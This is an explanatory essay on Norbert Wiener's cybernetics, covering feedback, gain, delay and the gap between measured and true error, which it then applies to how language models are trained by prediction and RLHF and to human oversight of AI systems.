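# Wiener's account of control as error correction, applied to AI systems and human oversight

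## Wiener's account of control by feedback

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is feedback, the use of information about the results of an action to adjust the next action. A thermostat works this way, and so does a driver keeping to a lane. AI developers use feedback to train a system, scoring what it does and adjusting it. Human oversight uses feedback again when someone watches the finished system and steps in if it goes wrong. In both cases, people have to state a goal, measure what happened and correct the difference soon enough to matter. If they do any of these badly, the feedback loop can run smoothly and still produce the wrong result.

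In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) defined feedback as controlling a machine by its "actual performance rather than its expected performance". His first example was an elevator. If the outer door unlocked just because the car had been sent to that floor, a passenger could step into an empty shaft when the car was delayed. A safe mechanism unlocks the door only after detecting that the car has arrived.

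### The parts of a loop

Wiener's next example is an anti-aircraft gun. A gun-pointer reads his instruments and sends the gun an order to swing to a certain position. The gun swings easily in warm weather, but the same order moves it more slowly when the grease is stiff from cold or mixed with sand. Engineers therefore add an element that measures how far the gun lags behind its ordered position and uses the lag to give the gun an extra push.

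Suppose the order is an elevation of 40 degrees and the gun has reached 34. The 40 degrees is the *stated goal*, the target that someone has actually given to the loop. The reading of 34 is the *signal*, the measurement of what has happened. Subtracting one from the other gives the *measured error*:

measured error = stated goal − signal = 40° − 34° = 6°

The *controller* is the element that turns those 6 degrees into a push, and the *controlled system* is the gun. The cold grease is a *disturbance*, an outside influence that drives the result away from the goal. The controller doesn't have to measure the temperature or model the grease, because it responds to the lag, whatever the cause. A plan worked out in advance would need a separate push for every temperature, and would fail if sand got into the mechanism.

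The mechanism corrects only those 6 degrees of measured error. If the aircraft has turned and 40 degrees is now the wrong angle, the gun will still settle at 40 and the shell will miss. The shell will also miss if the order was right but the gauge reads 6 degrees too high. In both cases the measured error falls to zero while the *true error*, what people want minus what happened, stays large.

The gun's feedback is negative, meaning that it acts against a deviation from the goal. One of Wiener's examples in *Cybernetics* (1948) is James Watt's governor for the steam engine, in which two balls hang on rods from a rotating shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing upward and a linkage closes the steam valves; when it slows down, they drop and the linkage opens the valves again. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation because part of the output returns with the same sign as the input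 and adds to it, as in some electrical amplifiers. A loop designed to be negative can also turn positive if it corrects too strongly, so that the gun swings past its mark and then further past it on the way back.

Wiener thought that people move by negative feedback too. A man who reaches for a cigar decides only to pick it up. He does not choose which muscles to contract, and often could not name them. As he reaches, his muscles respond to the distance still to go, so the same decision works from many starting positions and with a tired arm. Similarly, a driver can handle a light Austin or a heavy truck without forming separate habits for each, because he steers by what the vehicle is doing.

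Wiener illustrated the importance of feedback with patients who have tabes dorsalis, a late form of syphilis that damages the part of the spinal cord receiving sensation from the legs. Their muscles are sound, and they can move their legs when asked. But they walk with their eyes fixed on the ground and their feet, using sight in place of the missing sensation, and they cannot stand when blindfolded.

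Control is *open loop* if it follows a plan without checking the results, and *closed loop* if it checks them. Wiener's example of open-loop control was the little figures that dance on top of a music box. The mechanism drives the figures but receives nothing back from them, so what they have just done has practically no effect on what they do next. He contrasted them with a kitten batting at a swinging spool. When the spool is on its left, the kitten catches it with its left paw, guided by messages from its own joints, muscles and tendons.

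Feedback in Wiener's sense requires information about the results of the machine's own action, so a machine can have a sensor and still lack feedback. He mentions the doors at Pennsylvania Station in New York, which opened when a passenger interrupted a beam of light. Such a door responds to the outside world, but nothing in the arrangement he describes would detect a jammed motor.

Feedback can also correct a system's general method. In a broader definition from the same book, feedback controls a system "by reinserting into it the results of its past performance". If the results only regulate the next movement, this is the ordinary feedback of control engineers. If they change the general method, Wiener was willing to call the process learning. An animal in a maze, for example, has to register whether its whole plan succeeded and change the plan if it did not. His mechanical example was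 a telephone system from the Dutch company Philips, which recorded a subscriber's past calls and gave better service to the connections the subscriber used most. Training an AI system is feedback of this second kind.

### From the steam governor to the anti-aircraft predictor

Pickering points out in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that engineers had used negative feedback in steam-engine governors and domestic thermostats long before Wiener wrote about it. Wiener himself credited the first significant paper on the subject to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who published an analysis of governors in 1868. In *Between Human and Machine*, Mindell (2002) places the theoretical and practical foundations of control engineering between the two world wars, in several separate engineering cultures. According to Pickering, Wiener and his collaborators' new step was to propose a single analysis for machines,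 animals and people.

Wiener's account grew out of a weapons project that failed. In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who was in charge of American war research, and was soon working on anti-aircraft fire. A shell took up to 20 seconds to reach its target, according to *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison. Nobody could correct the shell in flight, so the gun had to be aimed using a forecast of where the plane would be. Feedback in the gun brought the barrel to the ordered angle, but working out which angle to order was harder.

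Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast a plane's position from its recent track. This seemed feasible because a pilot cannot dodge freely. Too sharp a turn makes him black out or breaks up the aircraft, the controls take time to alter the flight path, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. These limits leave regularities in the track that a statistical method might detect. Since people on the ground had no access to the cockpit, Wiener treated pilot and plane as a single unit with inputs and outputs. He then analysed the anti-aircraft gunner in the same way, including his reaction time.

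The predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and data from one pilot were of little use in predicting another's flight. Officials who saw it were still impressed, and Najafi and Galison describe its short forecasts as uncanny. According to the foreword to a wartime report of Wiener's results, these particular applications had not turned out to be of practical importance. Wiener later conceded in *Cybernetics* that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight.

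The hypothesis that survived was that people's voluntary movement depends on feedback. If so, it should sometimes fail as an overdriven machine does, by swinging back and forth across the target. Wiener and Bigelow asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist then at Harvard Medical School, whether any patients overshoot when reaching for something like a pencil and go into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered immediately that the condition was well known. Doctors call it purpose tremor, and it often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. Wiener considered this "a most significant confirmation". That seems a little strong for a resemblance between symptoms and the behaviour of a machine, but he had made the prediction before he knew the answer.

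### Purpose as the correction of error

In their short philosophical essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) sought a meaning for "purpose" that an observer could apply from outside, by comparing an object's inputs with its outputs. They proposed that behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. They classified behaviour through a series of divisions, each splitting one branch of the previous division.

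| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a bird in soaring flight |
| Can one interpret the active behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal modify the purposeful behaviour while it is under way? | Feedback: a machine that steers by the light of a moving target | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
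| Does the feedback behaviour anticipate where the target will be? | Predictive: a cat running to where the mouse is going | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

A clock serves its owner's purpose, but the essay does not class its performance as purposeful because its movement has no final condition to reach. The essay also distinguishes orders of prediction. The cat predicts one path, while a person who throws a stone at a moving target must predict both the target's path and the stone's.

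Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet their third division includes a class of purposeful behaviour without it. The snake suggests how to reconcile the two. It needs some signal from the frog before it strikes, but the strike is so fast that nerve impulses from the eye would probably not reach the muscles in time to change it. The two classes differ in whether information arrives while the action can still change. By this standard, a shell resembles the snake's strike, and a target-seeking torpedo resembles the cat.

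The definition is more exact for feedback behaviour, which is controlled by the error, the difference between the object's state at a given time and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose. The three called such behaviour "teleological", a word that had fallen into discredit because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. Their version needs no influence from the future, since a torpedo turns because of where its target is now. Philosophers soon objected that the definition was far too broad. It is still useful to anyone who builds a machine to serve people, because the machine's purpose in this sense is the condition toward which it actually corrects itself, which may differ from the one its owner had in mind.

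### Why an order needs an answer

In 1947, Wiener and Rosenblueth's circle named the whole field "cybernetics", from the Greek *kubernetes*, or steersman, which is also the root of "governor". The 1948 book used the name as its title, and its subtitle paired control with communication.

Wiener treated control and communication together because he regarded an order as a message. He saw no difference in technique between sending a command and sending a statement of fact. Messages generally become less coherent in transit, and never more coherent, so whoever gives an order needs a message back showing that the other party has understood and obeyed it. Wiener held that the situation is essentially the same when the other party is a machine, since it matters little to the person giving the order whether the sign of compliance has passed through a machine or a human being.

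*Cybernetics* describes a navy practice in which a subordinate repeats each order to his superior to show that he has heard and understood it. A railway signalman who pulls a lever needs to know whether the switch or signal moved, because the switch may have frozen or snow may have bent the signal arm. Each switch and signal therefore has an indicator in his tower, called a "telltale", that shows its actual state. Wiener called the telltale the mechanical equivalent of the navy's repetition. That is not quite right, because a sailor can repeat an order perfectly and then fail to carry it out.

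Wiener gave the example of the Panama Canal's control rooms, where telltales show both that the towing locomotives, sluices and gates have received their orders and that they have carried them out. Without the second kind of information, he wrote, the lock master might assume that a locomotive had stopped and send a battleship into the gates. He applied the same rule to the American Revolution, when two British armies were supposed to meet at Saratoga, one coming from Canada and the other from New York. Through carelessness, an order never left England, and General Burgoyne's force met with disaster. Wiener believed that a proper system of two-way communication would have prevented it. He also warned the heads of governments, universities and corporations that they may base their policy on a complete misconception of facts their subordinates know if messages only travel downward.

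### A loop that passes through people

The signalman is part of his loop because he reads the telltales, compares them with what he intended and acts again, whereas a thermostat's loop includes no person. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener explained why he thought this difference important. He argued that people usually realise their wishes by comparing their progress at intermediate stages with what they had anticipated. In this process "the feedback goes through us", and people can turn back before it is too late.

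Suppose a couple is having a kitchen built. On the second day they see a cupboard going up across the window and stop the work. Their instructions never mentioned the window, and they may not have known they cared about it until they saw the cupboard blocking the light. The builder was following the stated goal without error. The couple noticed part of the true error by looking at the half-finished room, and they responded by changing the goal.

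Wiener thought that the possibilities for catastrophe increase greatly if the whole loop sits inside a machine and nobody can inspect it until it has reached the final goal. The machine may still correct itself, perhaps faster and more accurately than a person would, but always toward the goal someone gave it at the start. Its designers must therefore foresee every step of the process. People who remain in the loop can manage with what he called a "tentative foresight", which reaches up to a certain point and can be extended as new difficulties arise.

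Wiener wrote that he would very much hate to ride on the first trial of a car regulated by photoelectric feedback, unless it had a handle he could use to take control if he found himself about to drive into a tree. The handle puts a person back into the loop, but this relies on the unstated assumptions that the passenger can see the tree, knows that hitting it would be bad, and has time to reach the handle.

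## How feedback reduces error and when it fails

A feedback loop can hold a result steady even when nobody knows exactly how the machine inside it behaves. Wiener derived this in the fourth chapter of *Cybernetics*, and the same algebra shows how a loop can oscillate until it breaks.

### The feedback formula

Wiener's example is a motor with a subtractor in front of it. Call the order X and the motor's actual input Y. The motor multiplies its input by A, so its output is AY. An instrument multiplies this output by a fixed factor λ and sends it back, and the subtractor takes it away from the order:

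Y = X − λAY

In the terms used for the anti-aircraft gun, X is the stated goal, λAY is the signal and Y is the measured error. Collecting the terms in Y gives

Y = X / (1 + λA)

output = AY = X × A / (1 + λA)

So the whole loop multiplies its input by A/(1 + λA). The product λA is the *loop gain*, the factor by which a signal's size changes on one trip around the loop.

Suppose that A is 9 and λ is 1. An order of 100 then produces an output of 90 and leaves a measured error of 10, which is just enough to drive the motor to 90. If wear reduces the motor's strength by a fifth, A falls to 7.2. The output would fall by 20 percent without feedback, but with feedback it falls by 2.4 percent, to 87.8, because the weaker output raises the measured error to 12.2 and the motor gets a larger input. If A had risen by a fifth instead, the output would have risen by 1.7 percent. Wiener's general result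 is that the loop divides a small fractional change in A by 1 + λA. Here 1 + λA is 10, so a 20 percent change becomes about 2 percent.

Feedback lets people control things they only partly understand. The designer needs a large loop gain with the right sign, but doesn't need to know its exact value. When λA is much larger than 1, A/(1 + λA) is close to 1/λ, so the result hardly depends on A. Wear, friction and gaps in the designer's knowledge of the motor make A uncertain, but that uncertainty has little effect on the output.

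Telephone engineers used feedback to reduce error before Wiener wrote about it. *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) describes amplifiers deliberately built with about 100 times more voltage gain than necessary, whose output was fed back to remove the excess. When the supply rose from 240 to 260 volts, the amplification varied by less than 0.01 decibels, or about 0.1 percent in voltage. A conventional amplifier of similar size would have varied by about 0.7 decibels, or 8 percent. The difference matters on long lines, where a call passes through many amplifiers in a row, such as the seventy in Black's field trial in Morristown, New Jersey. If seventy conventional amplifiers all drifted by 0.7 decibels in the same direction, the final voltage would be wrong by a factor of about 280, compared with at most 8 percent with feedback.

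Feedback does not protect against errors in the measuring instrument. Black noted that changes in the feedback circuit affect the result almost in full. In the motor example, if the instrument drifts so that λ rises from 1 to 1.2, the output falls from 90 to about 76. A high-gain loop is therefore about as accurate as its measurement, however good or bad the motor is.

### Gain, delay and oscillation

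Raising the gain can fail to reduce error if the motor responds late. Wiener's A describes how the motor responds to inputs that vary at different speeds, and a delay can turn a correction into its opposite. If a deviation swings regularly between too high and too low, a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes upward when the deviation is already upward. In the formula, λA is then negative. At λA = −1 the denominator is zero, and the swing keeps going without any command. Wiener's example is a ship's steering engine that goes into a wild oscillation, called "hunting", and breaks down.

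A small model makes the limit exact:

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(r − x(t−d))

At each step the controller reads the state x as it was d steps earlier, compares it with the stated goal r, and adds k times the difference. The gain is k and the delay is d.

With no delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, where k is the gain. A gain of 0.5 halves the error at each step, and a gain of 1 removes it in one step. At 1.5 the state overshoots, but the error still halves each time and shrinks toward zero. At 2 the error changes sign at each step without shrinking, and above 2 it grows.

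Suppose someone in a shower wants water at 38°, and the water has been running at 28°. The water takes one step to travel from the tap to the bather, so the bather always reacts to the previous setting. The table gives the temperature at the tap.

| Step | Gain 1.5, no delay | Gain 0.5, delay 1 | Gain 1, delay 1 | Gain 1.5, delay 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 1 | 43 | 33 | 38 | 43 |
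| 2 | 35.5 | 38 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 39.3 | 40.5 | 48 | 50.5 |
| 4 | 37.4 | 40.5 | 38 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 28 | 1.8 |

In the column with a gain of 1 and a delay of 1, the tap is already at the correct 38° at step 1, but the bather still feels water at 28° and adds another 10°. At step 2 the bather feels water at 38° and leaves the tap alone, although it is now at 48°. The cycle repeats every six steps. With a gain of 1.5 and the same delay, the swings grow until the tap can turn no further. Without the delay, the temperature settles quickly even at that gain.

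To find the limit for any delay, one can look for errors that multiply by a constant z at every step. This turns the rule into z^(d+1) − z^d + k = 0, and the error dies away if every solution z has a size below 1. For positive gains, that happens when

k < 2 sin(π / (2(2d+1)))

| Delay in steps | Gain at which swings stop dying away | Highest gain without any overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
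| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.148 |
| 10 | about 0.15 | about 0.035 |

For long delays, the permitted gain is roughly inversely proportional to the delay. The controller in a slow loop not only receives old information but must also respond to it weakly.

The same limit appears in the training of neural networks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PipeMare*, studied dividing a network's layers among processors that work at the same time. The processors then compute some corrections from older values of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers proved the formula above for a one-variable model and showed that a step size of 0.2 with a delay of 10 diverges, because the limit at that delay is about 0.15. They found the same kind of failure in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and reduced the step size for layers with longer delays. *One-Step Gradient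 Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel* (2026) argues that short delays need not be serious in practice for language models. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) shows that a delayed run stays close to an undelayed one while the signal outweighs the noise and the updates barely change.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the thing under control changes. Wiener points out that the loops that keep body temperature and blood chemistry within narrow limits work through slow nerve fibres and hormones. These are fast enough because few of the changes they correct do lasting damage within a fraction of a second, but the loops that move a hand need faster nerves.

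### Why one loop may not be enough

Many systems respond gradually rather than after a fixed delay. When a cold thermometer is put in warm water, its reading starts to rise at once but takes time to reach the water's temperature. Engineers call this a lag. Wiener compared loops with one, two or three equal lags in a row, and found that loops with one or two are stable at any gain, but a loop with three can be unstable.

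The half-cycle delay again explains this. A single lag can delay a swing by at most a quarter of a cycle. Two lags could delay it by half a cycle only if the swing were infinitely fast, and they would smooth such a swing away. With three, there is a speed at which each lag delays the swing by a sixth of a cycle and halves its size. Together they delay it by half a cycle and shrink it to an eighth, so a gain of 8 is enough to keep it going. *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook (Åström and Murray, 2020), gives the same limit for this case.

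Wiener's example of a system that needs more than one loop is a ship steering by gyrocompass, which he took from a textbook by L. A. MacColl. In the simplest arrangement, the ship's deviation from its set course opens the valves of the steering engine, so the rudder keeps turning as long as any deviation remains. Suppose the ship points 10 degrees too far left. The rudder moves right and the ship begins to swing back, but the rudder keeps moving right until the deviation is zero. The rudder is therefore furthest over when the ship is on course and turning fast. The ship swings past its course, and the rudder has to return to the centre before it can slow the turn. Wiener calculated that no gain makes this arrangement stable, even allowing for friction.

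A second loop inside the first solves the problem. It measures the rudder's angle and closes the valves when this angle matches the deviation. The rudder then returns to the centre as the ship returns to its course, and friction can damp the remaining swing. In Wiener's model the ship is now stable at any gain. The compass, the steering engine and the goal are the same, but the controller has one more measurement, taken closer to its own action.

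Wiener thought the human body was built like this too. The voluntary loop that guides a hand to a glass relies on postural loops that maintain muscle tone. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that purpose tremor, which Wiener traced to the voluntary loop, does not appear at rest. Parkinson's disease, which Wiener attributed to the postural loops, typically produces a tremor at rest that often eases during a task. According to Wiener, some surgeons with the disease operated quite efficiently.

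### Correcting for present, past and expected error

A controller can also use the same measurement in more than one way. The most common design in engineering adds up as many as three corrections:

correction = kP × (present error) + kI × (accumulated past error) + kD × (rate of change of error)

Engineers call the three parts proportional, integral and derivative, and the whole design PID control. All three work on the measured error.

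Proportional correction responds to the current error, like the motor in Wiener's formula. It usually leaves some error behind, because the motor has no input without a measured error. Åström and Murray illustrate this with the three-lag system, whose output settles 50, 33 and 17 percent short of its goal at gains of 1, 2 and 5. The system becomes unstable at a gain of 8, where the shortfall would be 11 percent, so proportional correction alone cannot reduce it that far.

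Integral correction removes this shortfall by adding up the error over time. Suppose the loop has settled, so that the correction is constant. If any measured error remained, its running total would keep growing and the correction would keep changing, so the measured error must be zero. This holds even for a complex or poorly understood system, as long as it settles. Too much integral correction can prevent settling, because the total built up during a long error keeps pushing the system after the error is gone. The shower bather uses integral correction, because the position of the tap is the sum of all the adjustments so far.

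Derivative correction predicts the error by extending its present trend in a straight line. Suppose a gun is 6 degrees short of its ordered angle and closing at 2 degrees per second. A controller that predicts two seconds ahead calculates an error of only 2 degrees and eases off, which prevents an overshoot. But it also extends meaningless trends. If the gauge flickers by a tenth of a degree within a hundredth of a second, the controller calculates a speed of 10 degrees per second, and the predicted error jumps by 20 degrees. Åström and Murray cite a survey of controllers on more than 100 boiler and turbine units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4 percent used proportional and integral correction and only 3.7 percent used all three.

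Wiener described a more ambitious way of looking ahead, called *anticipatory feedback*. When someone shoots at a duck, the error to reduce is the distance between the gun's aim and the duck's future position. Similarly, a controller for a slow machine can include a predictor, built from statistics on the orders the machine usually receives, to speed up its response. Wiener was confident that this would improve performance at a given gain, but doubted that it would raise the highest stable gain by much. Adding a predictor also makes the loop depend on the forecast, which was the weak point of his anti-aircraft predictor.

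His other refinement, *informative feedback*, uses small test actions to learn how the controlled system responds. Before risking an ordinary turn on an icy road, for example, a driver gives the wheel a series of quick, slight turns, large enough to feel whether the tyres grip but too small to cause a serious skid, and then steers accordingly. Wiener sketched a mechanical version in which the controller adds a weak, rapid vibration to its orders, separates the response to the vibration from the rest of the output, and uses that response to adjust its own settings.

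Wiener stated three conditions for using small, fast tests to guide control. First, the system must change slowly compared with the orders it receives. The stiffness of a gun turret's grease, for example, stays nearly the same over a few swings. Second, the reading must be accurate. Third, the response to the test must be a good guide to the response to large, slow actions. This condition can fail on a road where a car grips at every slight turn of the wheel but skids on a real bend.

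### The error that feedback lets through

Even a well-designed feedback loop must let some error occur before it can correct it. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who became one of the main theorists of cybernetics, gave the example of a water bath controlled by a thermostat. When someone approaches with a cold flask to put in the water, the thermostat gets no information about the flask until the water has begun to cool, so it can limit the cooling but not prevent it. Ashby's general point was that a controller driven only by error gets information about disturbances only through their effects. The better it suppresses those effects, the less information it gets, and suppressing them completely would leave it with none, so it can only partly succeed.

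This is consistent with the proof that integral correction brings the measured error to zero. Integral correction removes the error after a steady disturbance has caused it, whereas Ashby was concerned with the period before the error is removed, when the bath is cooling and the heater has not yet compensated.

Ashby still considered such control very valuable, because small errors often come before large ones. An animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and the early ones can prompt it to drink. The argument depends on errors growing gradually; if the first error is fatal, the controller has to respond to something earlier. A mouse that runs for its hole when the cat appears is reacting to the threat, since being caught would give it little chance to learn. Ashby also mentions ways of getting information sooner, such as a sense of smell, or a telegraph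 cable that lets a port prepare for a ship with a perishable cargo.

Heavy feedback has another drawback. Wiener observed that it steadies a system against slow changes but generally makes it less steady against some fast ones. This can happen in the shower even if the bather feels each change at once. Suppose the boiler makes the water 1° too hot in one step and 1° too cold in the next, and keeps alternating. If nobody touches the tap, the water is never more than 1° off. A bather who corrects the whole error after every step turns the tap down by 1° just as the boiler turns cold, so the water is now 2° too cold. The next correction makes it 2° too hot. If the boiler had run steadily 1° too hot, the same bather would have fixed the temperature in one step.

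The engineer Hendrik Bode found an exact law behind this trade-off. It concerns the ratio of the size of the error with feedback to its size without feedback, at each speed of disturbance. Feedback helps where this ratio is below 1 and does harm where it is above 1. Bode showed that the logarithm of the ratio, added up over all speeds, is zero for an ordinary stable system, provided that the system and the controller respond only up to some limited speed. Reducing error in one range of speeds therefore increases it in another. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, compared the designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt around but never get rid of it.

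Stein argued that a controller cannot make the harm unnoticeable by spreading it thinly over very fast disturbances. That would require precise control at all those speeds, and real equipment is predictable only up to a certain speed. The harm has to fit into the range where the controller still works.

For systems that run away when left alone, the total is greater than zero, so feedback must do more harm than good on average over the range of speeds. People accept this because the system would not work at all without feedback. Stein's example is balancing a stick upright on the hand. A short stick falls faster than a long one, so it is harder to balance. He calculated that the difficulty rises steeply below about a foot and a half. In his lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) reached nearly the same figure from the delay in human nerves. With a lag of 0.07 seconds, a person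 needs a stick of about half a metre. A camera-based controller with a lag of 0.02 seconds can balance one of 4 centimetres.

Runaway systems also put a lower limit on the gain. Suppose that a deviation doubles at every step unless something corrects it, and that the controller reacts to the reading from one step before. No fixed gain works, because the gain must be above 1 to stop the growth and below 1 to avoid growing swings. The controller would need a forecast of the present state, a shorter delay, or a system with slower growth.

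Sometimes the only remedy is to change the system itself. Designers of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, spent years trying to achieve a certain margin of safety against oscillation. A short calculation in Åström's slides shows that no controller could achieve that margin, because of the aircraft's own dynamics. The slides also describe a motorcycle steered by its rear wheel, which the US Department of Transportation commissioned as a safe design but nobody could ride.

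### Errors outside the measured error

Everything so far has been about reducing the measured error, but people care about the true error. The definitions alone are enough to connect the two:

true error = measured error + (wanted − stated goal) + (signal − actual outcome)

The measured error is the stated goal minus the signal, so the stated goal and the signal cancel on the right-hand side, leaving the wanted result minus the actual outcome. Wiener did not write the relation this way, but doing so separates failures that he often describes together in his examples.

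Suppose people want a room at 20°, but someone has set the dial to 22° and the thermometer reads 1° too low. The heating runs until the thermometer shows 22°, when the room is actually at 23°.

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 22° − 22° | 0° |
| Error in the goal | 20° − 22° | −2° |
| Error in the signal | 22° − 23° | −1° |
| True error | 20° − 23° | −3° |

The room is 3° too warm, but the thermostat's measured error is zero. Changing the gain, adding integral correction or shortening the delay would not fix this, because all three act on the measured error. A better controller would only bring the room to 23° sooner and hold it there more firmly.

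A stronger feedback loop can slightly increase the effect of a sensor's error. By Åström's formula, the share of the error that reaches the outcome is the loop gain divided by one plus the loop gain. With proportional correction and a loop gain of 9, a thermometer that reads 1° low makes the room 0.9° warmer than an accurate one would. With a loop gain of 99, the room is 0.99° warmer.

Delay can come from the heater or the thermometer. A slow heater leaves the measured error large for longer. A slow thermometer adds error to the signal while the temperature is changing, because it shows an earlier temperature.

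Errors in the goal and in the signal can also cancel each other. Suppose a room should be at 20°, but the dial is set to 22° and the thermometer reads 2° too high. The room settles at 20°. If a technician then repairs only the thermometer, the room becomes 2° too warm. So a good outcome doesn't prove that the goal and the signal are right, and fixing only one of them can make the outcome worse.

Someone needs information the thermostat lacks to notice the 3° error in the original room. A person who feels too warm and turns the dial down to 19° will bring the room to 20° without learning whether the dial or the thermometer was wrong.

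## Feedback loops that train and steer AI systems

A large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, is part of several feedback loops that run at very different speeds. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) describe such a model as a set of nested dynamical systems, whose states change step by step according to a rule.

Suppose a user asks a model to book a flight, and the model asks what time of day would suit. This exchange is one step on what the two authors call the interaction axis. The model builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, along the generation axis. For each token, the model passes through its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, which form the depth axis. Within a layer, information moves between positions in the text, along the token axis. A step on a slower axis has to wait for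 the faster ones, so a reply of eleven tokens takes eleven passes through the layers.

Training is slower than all four because it changes the model's weights over very many examples. Amo Alonso and Pavone regard both weight updates and corrections to a running model as feedback that acts on different parts of the system at different speeds. The table lists the loops from slowest to fastest.

| Loop | Stated goal | Signal | Correction | Controlled system |
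|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | The token that really comes next | The probabilities the model gives | A change in the weights | The model |
| Learning from human feedback | A high score from a model trained on human judgments | The score of a finished output | A change in the weights | The model |
| Agent loop | A finished task, such as code that passes its tests | The results that tools return | The next action | The code, website or machine the agent works on |
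| Guardrail | Staying clear of a defined failure | A forecast of how close the failure will come | A replacement action | The agent and its surroundings |
| Steering | A chosen level of some internal feature | A reading of the model's internal state | A push to that state | The running model |

In the agent loop, the model is the controller. In the other four, it is at least part of the controlled system.

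### Learning from prediction error

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. A training program gives the model a stretch of existing text and compares the probabilities it assigns to the next token with the token that really follows. The *loss* measures how bad the prediction was, usually as minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true token. *Gradient descent* then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

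new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss)

The slope shows how much the loss would change if the weight rose slightly. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step and acts as a gain.

A model with a single weight shows why this is error correction. Suppose that in the training text "morning" follows "good" 70 percent of the time, and "night" follows it otherwise. The model gives "morning" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is its only weight. Averaged over the text, the slope of the loss is p − 0.7, so the rule becomes

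new w = old w + η × (0.7 − p)

The bracket is the measured error, and the frequency in the text is the stated goal. If w starts at 0, the model gives "morning" a probability of 50 percent, and the error is 20 percentage points. With a learning rate of 4, the first step raises the probability to 69.0 percent and the second to 69.8. With a learning rate of 12, the first step overshoots to 92 percent, the second drops to 45, and the probability eventually swings between about 46 and 94 percent. Near the goal, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.21η, so the model can't settle there if the learning rate η is above about 9.5, the same kind of limit the shower bather faced.

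A modern model has between a billion and a trillion weights. Backpropagation works backward through the layers to calculate each weight's slope, which is how much a small change in that weight would affect the error. According to Amo Alonso and Pavone, H. J. Kelley first formulated this procedure in 1960 as a method of optimal control. Gradient descent uses these slopes, so it relies on much more information about the system it controls than a thermostat does. Developers can use the slopes to predict how a small change in the weights will affect the loss on the training text, but not how the model will behave elsewhere.

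Pretraining corrects a model's weights in a closed loop, but it runs text prediction in an open loop because the model's predictions are not fed back as input. Instead, the training program supplies the true text before each prediction. In use, the model has to continue from its own tokens, so an early mistake becomes part of the input to every later prediction. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *exposure bias*. Amo Alonso and Pavone compare it to the finding that a model of industrial equipment fit to data collected without feedback can be arbitrarily poor in the conditions that feedback later creates.

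Training on demonstrations has the same weakness. An agent that learns by copying an expert's actions isn't trained on the situations its own mistakes lead to. One remedy is dataset aggregation, in which the learner acts, the expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner reached, and these answers are added to the training data.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A model that predicts text well has learned what people write, which may not be what a user wants to read. Developers therefore usually train it further on a smaller set of example answers. They then use *reinforcement learning*, which gives the model's own outputs a score, called the reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For some tasks a program can calculate the reward, for instance by checking a mathematical proof. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*,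 or RLHF, derives it from people's judgments.

The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. A common method subtracts the second answer's score from the first's and converts the difference into the probability that a person will prefer the first answer, using the formula from the one-weight example. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a difference of 1 gives 73 percent. If people choose the first answer more often than predicted, training increases the difference. The reward model also learns by correcting prediction error, but it predicts human choices instead of text.

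The next step trains the *policy*, which is the language model viewed as a way of choosing outputs. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more likely. This correction is much less specific than the one in pretraining, where every token has its own correct target. A 300-token answer gets a single score, and the basic method applies that score to all 300 tokens, whether or not each one contributed to it.

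Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

adjusted reward = reward − β × log(probability now / probability in the starting model)

Suppose the starting model gives two possible answers equal probability, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. Without a penalty, training would push the first answer toward 100 percent. With the penalty, training settles where both answers have the same adjusted reward, which happens when the first is e^(1/β) times as likely as the second. The first answer then has a probability of 73 percent if β is 1, 88 percent if β is 0.5, and over 99.99 percent if β is 0.1. The penalty limits how far a faulty reward can pull the policy from the starting model, but it does not correct the reward.

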